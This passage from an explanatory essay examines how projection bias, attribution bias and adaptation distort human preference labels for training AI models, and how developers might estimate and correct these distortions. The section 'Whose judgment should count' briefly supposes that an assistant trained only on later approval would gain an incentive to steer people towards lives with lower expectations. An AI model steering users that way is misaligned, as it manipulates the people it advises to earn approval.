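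Practice can improve one prediction without improving similar ones. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which buyers' agents made offers for an object over five rounds, learning after each round whether their offers had been too high or too low. The agents started too low but approached the most profitable price by the end. When the object was replaced with another of similar value, they went back to offering too little. They had learned the price of the first object, but not that owning something makes people value it more. A rater who gets feedback on holidays might likewise learn to rate beaches lower when working in January, but still recommend too many jumpers for a spring trip.

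Training changes how people label in some tasks. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare short routes in a driving game, where each move subtracted one point, each coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. The researchers could train people to prefer either the route with the higher score so far or the one closer to the best possible play. Rewording the question also worked in some settings. But when participants had to apply their training in a new setting, they showed no sign of following one of the two rules, possibly because it was too tiring.

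The game had a known score, so trainers could tell people exactly what to look for, but raters comparing plans for a holiday next August have no such score. A developer could still reword the question from "Which plan do you prefer?" to "Which plan will this person be more glad of in August?" This takes almost no effort and makes the task clearer, but raters still have to make the kind of prediction that people get wrong.

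Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people make rules for themselves, such as counting to ten before replying or never buying a car on a first visit to a dealer, because they know they are prone to the bias. These rules change when people decide, without requiring them to predict their future states better. Scheduling raters' work applies the same approach to labels, even if the raters don't know that their state affects them.

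### Errors in hindsight

Hindsight ratings don't require people to predict anything, and the shopping chatbots trained on them gave much better advice. But those customers only had to learn whether a television met their requirement, while a returning holidaymaker has to judge an experience, and her state during the holiday can distort that judgment.

Economists call this attribution bias. Haggag, Pope and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice*, give the example of someone who tries a restaurant when very hungry and later rates its mediocre food highly. They varied people's thirst before giving them a new drink to try, and studied how the weather on visitors' last trip to an amusement park affected whether they planned to return and whether they did. In both cases, they found that people attributed some of the effect of a temporary state to the product itself. One university's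 publication index labels the article as retracted. The label may refer to a duplicate record, since the article has two digital identifiers, but the paper's status is too uncertain for its findings to settle the question.

A 1974 experiment by Dutton and Aron also supports the idea. Men who met a woman on a frightening suspension bridge were more likely to contact her later than men who met her on a safer one. The men on the frightening bridge seem to have mistaken some of their fear for attraction.

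A rating can accurately record one experience and still mislead about the next. Suppose someone would rate a holiday at the Norwegian lakes 7 in a normal August but 3 in a fortnight of cold rain. If she goes in a wet year, her rating of 3 is accurate for that holiday. But if she then predicts a 5 for a normal August, she shows attribution bias, because she blames the lakes for some of the displeasure the rain caused. Collecting ratings from many different years, rather than from a single wet August, would largely solve this problem, since good and bad weather would balance out.

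Adaptation creates a different problem. If people get used to whatever happens to them, they will rate good and bad advice more alike in hindsight. Suppose one career is better than another by 5 points on the 10-point scale at first, but by only 1 point after ten years. If 6 points of enjoyment equal 1 point of Bradley-Terry score, as before, raters would prefer the better career 70% of the time at first and 54% of the time later. The developer would need far more labels to detect the difference. If people adapt more fully to the worse career, raters could come to prefer it.

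### Whose judgment should count

Whether that reversal would be an error depends on why the person is now content. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* describes several ways people adapt to poor health, including learning to use a walking stick, taking up a gentler sport and expecting less of themselves. Someone who has found a sport she likes is better off than a healthy person might predict, but someone who has only stopped hoping for more may not have gained much. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of arguments about who should value health, includes the worry that patients may limit their happiness to "what they come to see as achievable".

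The woman in January wants to enjoy her August holiday, so if she is wrong about how it will feel, she has clearly failed by her own standard. People can dispute how to judge choices that change what a person cares about. Suppose an assistant advises a medical student to leave her course for an easier office job. Ten years later she is content, no longer cares about medicine and rates the advice highly.

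The best reason to trust her later judgment is that she is living the life and knows things about it that she could only guess at before. Healthy people who imagine going blind tend to think about losing their sight, not about years of living without it. Letting her earlier judgment decide can also be cruel. If the healthy people who said they would refuse chemotherapy had put that in binding instructions, some might later have been denied treatment they had come to want.

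The best argument for following the student's present, considered wish is that a life contains commitments as well as pleasant feelings. She may want to become a doctor even if she would be just as content in an office. Her later approval is also partly a result of the advice. If she had stayed, she might have become a doctor and been equally glad of that choice, so asking her later doesn't settle which path she should take. Training an assistant only on later approval would even give it an incentive to steer people towards lives that lower their expectations.

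Loewenstein and colleagues treat projection bias as an error but acknowledge that it might sometimes protect people. Someone who underestimates how well she would adapt to paraplegia may take more care to avoid it. They see no reason to think the bias helps more often than it harms.

Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) conclude in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation* that neither patients' judgments nor healthy people's should alone determine how health states are valued. They argue that even if the public has the final say, it must first understand how patients value their own lives and how adaptation affects those values. When a choice will change a person's values, this approach is a better fit than using hindsight ratings alone. The medical student could hear from people who left and people who stayed, including some who regret their choice, and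 then decide which life she wants.

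## Corrections made after the labels are collected

Once raters have finished, a developer can no longer choose whom to ask or when, and has to infer people's actual preferences from biased choices. A strong taste and a biased prediction can produce the same choice. A rater who in January picks the beach over the lakes for an August trip may love the heat, or the cold may have swayed her against the lakes she would prefer in August. Collecting more labels like hers wouldn't show which explanation is right.

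### Why choices aren't enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns what she wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The rater might love beaches and choose well, hate beaches and reliably pick what she hates, or care about neither holiday and pick beaches out of habit. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each of these explanations can be adjusted to fit whatever she does next.

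Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest account of a person's behaviour is usually not the true one, because a realistic mixture of tastes and biases takes longer to describe than a person who wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Reversing both what she wants and how she chooses also adds almost nothing to the description, so an account in which she loves beaches and chooses well is about as simple as one in which she hates beaches and chooses badly. They conclude that an observer needs extra assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and that these can't be learned from behaviour alone.

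A natural assumption about projection bias is that people judge correctly when their present state matches the later one. The counting experiment supports this assumption, but preference labels can't confirm it.

Another approach is to learn the bias from data instead of assuming its form. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people plan, and used it to infer what they wanted. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the errors from the network's imprecise planning outweighed the benefit. They recommend a compromise between learning from data and using what psychologists know about human biases.

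A known bias can even help an observer infer what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a person can head for either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about her optimism learns which one she prefers.

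### Projection that looks like impatience

It is easy to assume the wrong bias. In *Times Are Changing*, Zhang (2021) had 430 online participants count zeros in large grids of digits, in two sessions two days apart. Each session had ten compulsory grids, followed by a two-minute rest. In the first session, participants stated the lowest wage they would accept for one more grid, to be counted either after that day's rest or at the end of the second session. Some answered after one compulsory grid, when they were fresh, and others after nine.

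Tired participants asked for more money than fresh ones, even for work two days away. The timing of the work mattered much less than whether participants were tired when they answered. An economist who didn't know about the tiredness would conclude that fresh participants cared less about future effort. The estimated discount factor, which measures how much a burden counts if it comes two days later, differed by up to 44% depending on when participants answered.

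Zhang also proves that choices made in a single state can't distinguish projection bias from impatience, because some degree of impatience can explain any choice that projection bias produces. The right correction depends on which one is the cause. Suppose a healthy rater rejects a health plan that requires daily exercise now and prevents pain in old age. If she rejects it because of projection bias, a developer who assumes impatience and gives more weight to her later years would be correcting the wrong error.

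In the second session, the wage gap between fresh and tired participants disappeared. Zhang takes this as evidence that the gap came from inexperience with the task rather than an inability to imagine another state. An α estimated from new raters might therefore overcorrect experienced raters' labels. But practice doesn't always reduce the bias, as the office workers' snack choices showed.

### Two states and two equations

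To estimate α, a developer needs labels from raters in different states. Let d(hot) be the true lead of the Norwegian lakes over the beach in August's heat, and d(cold) their lead for someone who is cold. Some raters judge the August holiday on a hot day and others on a cold one. The log-odds that they choose the lakes are

hot raters: L(hot) = d(hot)

cold raters: L(cold) = (1 − α) d(hot) + α d(cold)

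In the running example, these are 0.5 and −0.1. That makes two equations with three unknowns. Subtracting one from the other gives

α × [d(hot) − d(cold)] = 0.6

This fits α = 0.4 with d(cold) = −1 and α = 0.6 with d(cold) = −0.5 equally well. The developer can measure d(cold) by asking cold raters where they would rather be right now. If it is −1, then α = 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4.

So the developer must record the rater's state and the state in which the user will experience the result. For each state, some of the judgments must come from raters whose state matches the user's. The Amsterdam snack experiment almost has this design. The remaining group, hot raters judging for someone who will be cold, can be used as a check. With α = 0.4, the formula predicts log-odds of −0.4 for them, and a different result would suggest that α isn't the same in both directions.

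Estimating α precisely takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent labels in each of the three groups, the 95% confidence interval for α is about 0.30 to 0.50. With 100 in each, it is 0.07 to 0.73. The calculation also assumes that raters are equally careful in both states. Carelessness pulls log-odds towards zero, so it could explain a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 among cold raters, but not a fall to −0.1.

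### Undoing the bias

With α and both states known, the developer can solve the projection formula for the true lead:

d(later) = [L − α d(now)] / (1 − α)

For the cold raters, this gives (−0.1 + 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.5, which is correct. If the developer wrongly believed that α was 0.3, the answer would be 0.29, and if they believed it was 0.5, the answer would be 0.8. Any assumed α above 0.1 would still put the lakes first, so the ranking is much easier to correct here than the score. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved more generally that a small mistake about how people choose can, in contrived cases, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, but that under reasonable conditions the error grows at most in proportion to the mistake.

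The correction also magnifies noise. Dividing by 0.6 raises the standard error by two thirds, so the developer needs nearly three times as many labels for the same precision. The developer must ask raters a second question to get d(now) for each pair of answers.

A more basic problem is that a developer who has enough hot-weather labels to estimate α for these two holidays could train on those labels instead. The formula is worth using only if an α estimated from some requests also holds for others. The estimates in earlier sections came from studies of snacks, mugs, coats and dull work, and none came from people comparing pieces of advice. Applying an α estimated from meal plans to career advice would therefore be a guess.

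A cruder correction, reweighting the labels, doesn't require α. Suppose that four fifths of raters were tired when they compared revision timetables, but students are tired only half the time. The developer can count each rested rater's label 2.5 times and each tired rater's label 0.625 times. The mix of raters' states then matches the students', so the errors cancel on average, and the longer timetable's predicted lead rises from 0.14 to the correct 0.5. The uneven weights leave 1,000 labels about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't help if no rater was rested. Even when it corrects the average, the assistant would still adapt too little to individual students.

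### A personal bias for each shopper

*Probe* (Li and Zhao, 2023) estimates a separate bias for each user from purchases instead of preference labels. In the model, a shopper wants one video game and sees a discounted bundle that also contains others. Whether the bundle is worth buying depends on how likely she is to want the extra games later. If the true probability is p, she acts as if it were p raised to an exponent specific to her. With p = 0.25, an exponent of 0.5 gives a perceived probability of 0.5, while an exponent of 2 gives about 0.06.

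Li and Zhao chose this form because the 2003 formula requires knowing people's true future preferences, which sales records don't contain. They tested the model on 197,438 purchases by 20,899 users of Steam, an online games shop. The model predicted who would buy a bundle with an F1 score of 0.709, where 1 means no missed bundle purchases and no false alarms. The best rival method scored 0.689, and the model without the bias scored 0.569.

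That improvement is weak evidence of projection bias. When Li and Zhao gave every user the same bias, in either direction, the score was 0.570, almost the same as with no bias. Nearly all the benefit came from having separate numbers for each user and game. The model would give a low exponent both to someone who collects games and to someone who overestimates how much she will play them, because both buy many bundles. It has no variable for the shopper's state when she buys, so it can't show whether that state influenced her.

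The "true" probability is also doubtful, because Li and Zhao based it on how often people bought the bundle compared with the single game. If most buyers overestimated their future interest, it would include the same error. Li and Zhao also had to reconstruct the choices, since the records don't show which offers users saw. For each bundle sold, they assumed that the buyer had wanted the game she later played longest. They could have used the playing times for a better test, because an extra game that someone never opens is much like a returned coat.

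### Estimating disagreement and correcting scales

Some methods don't require a theory of the bias. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced alongside their result on Borda counts, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the probability that raters prefer A to B is

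Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, raters choose A 76% of the time. If both are 3, they choose it 59% of the time. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so more data won't necessarily reduce it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons, where some raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The models' training data didn't show which instruction applied. The researchers measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected that information was missing.

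They then scored each answer at the first percentile, near the bottom of its range. This makes a reward model avoid answers that some raters would strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. One version of the new method, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, did so 13% of the time when it used the low percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower than the standard model's.

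If half the raters were cold and half were hot, the beach should get a wide range of scores, which would alert the developer. But the range wouldn't show which half was right, or whether the weather was the cause. To check the cause, the developer could add the weather to the model's input and see whether r² rose. If all the raters were cold, they would agree and the method would detect nothing. Scoring at a low percentile is also unreliable, since it could favour a dull city break that nobody minds over lakes that most people would love in August.

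Raters also differ in how they use a scale. One may give every answer between 40 and 60, while another uses the full range from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after training by converting the reward model's score into each rater's own scale:

predicted rating = slope × score + offset

A rater's slope and offset are unreliable when she has given only a few ratings, so the method moves them towards the average rater's. The weight on her own estimate is τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² measures how much raters really differ and V measures the uncertainty in her estimate. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for AI answers, the method reduced the typical prediction error for 1,394 people from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, or 8.58%. It helped when a rater had given at least five ratings, but did worse than treating everyone alike when she had given about three.

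This wouldn't correct the January rater's ranking. An offset raises both holidays' scores equally, and a positive slope can't change their order, so the beach stays first. Raj proves this in general, and the reward model's accuracy in choosing between two answers was 68.34% both with and without the personal correction. The method is also designed for a person's lasting habits, not for a state that changes between morning and afternoon.

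Raj also tried relabelling the comparisons with the corrected scores and training new models on them. Accuracy on people whose data the models hadn't seen rose by 9 points for one model and 13 for another. But relabelling could be harmful when the raters have projection bias. If the original reward model had learned from cold raters that beaches are better, relabelling would replace some correct choices of the lakes with incorrect choices of the beaches.

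### Asking a language model to find biased labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge whether each label reflects a cognitive bias, and then give suspect labels less influence. They add a number β to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the probability of preferring A becomes 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B))). This β measures how reliably choices follow the scores, and has nothing to do with the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers normally use one value for all labels, whereas Horter and colleagues calculate one for each:

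β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

D is the judge's estimated probability that the label is biased, θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with D = 0.3 therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. With such a steep curve, the method comes close to discarding every label above the threshold.

Horter and colleagues took questions designed to reveal biases and turned each into a choice between a sound answer and a biased one. They then created labels, without human raters, in which the biased answer won three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. On 2,900 new questions, the original Mistral model chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. That share was about 1.8% after standard training on the biased labels and 67.6% after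 training with the adjusted labels.

The standard result shows how training can exaggerate a bias, since three quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer but the trained model chose it nearly every time. Using a smaller β for all labels didn't help, because it left the biased labels just as dominant. The results for other mixtures were:

| Biased labels for each sound label | Standard training | Adjusted labels |
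|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also improved a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. On a smaller dataset, the adjusted labels led to 49.2% sound answers, compared with 9–10% for standard training, but with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

The benefit depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with standard training. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the share rose by at most one point. Horter and colleagues had also helped the judge by checking it on 20 annotated examples of each type and reversing its verdicts where it was consistently wrong.

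Horter and colleagues did not test projection bias. Their smaller dataset covers eight other biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger one comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which narrowed a list of 188 biases to 30 that management research often discusses. Those 30 include hyperbolic discounting and the endowment effect, but not projection bias. Horter and colleagues used all of them except stereotyping.

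A judge would probably struggle to detect projection bias. Many of the errors in these datasets are visible in the question and answer, such as a claim that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. A cold rater's preference for a beach holiday contains no such mistake, and Horter and colleagues' judge is given the request, the two answers and the choice, but not whether the rater was cold. Projection bias shows up only when one compares choices made in different states, much as Malberg and colleagues measure a bias by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question.

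Suppose half the raters were cold and half were hot. In the running example, cold raters choose the beach 52.5% of the time and hot raters 37.8%. Learning that someone chose the beach therefore raises the probability that she was cold from 50% to only 58%.

Even telling the judge that a rater was cold wouldn't solve the problem. Most cold raters who choose the beach would have chosen it without the bias, which accounts for only about 28% of their beach labels. A perfectly calibrated judge would give each of these labels a D of 0.28. With the settings from the main experiment, β would be 0.97, so the correction would have almost no effect. A more suspicious judge, or a lower threshold, would mostly suppress the choices of people who like beaches. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but argue that they do so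 only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Those experiments can show that cold raters as a group choose the beach too often, but not which of them are mistaken. A developer who had recorded the weather would do better to compare or reweight the cold and warm groups than to ask a judge about individual labels.
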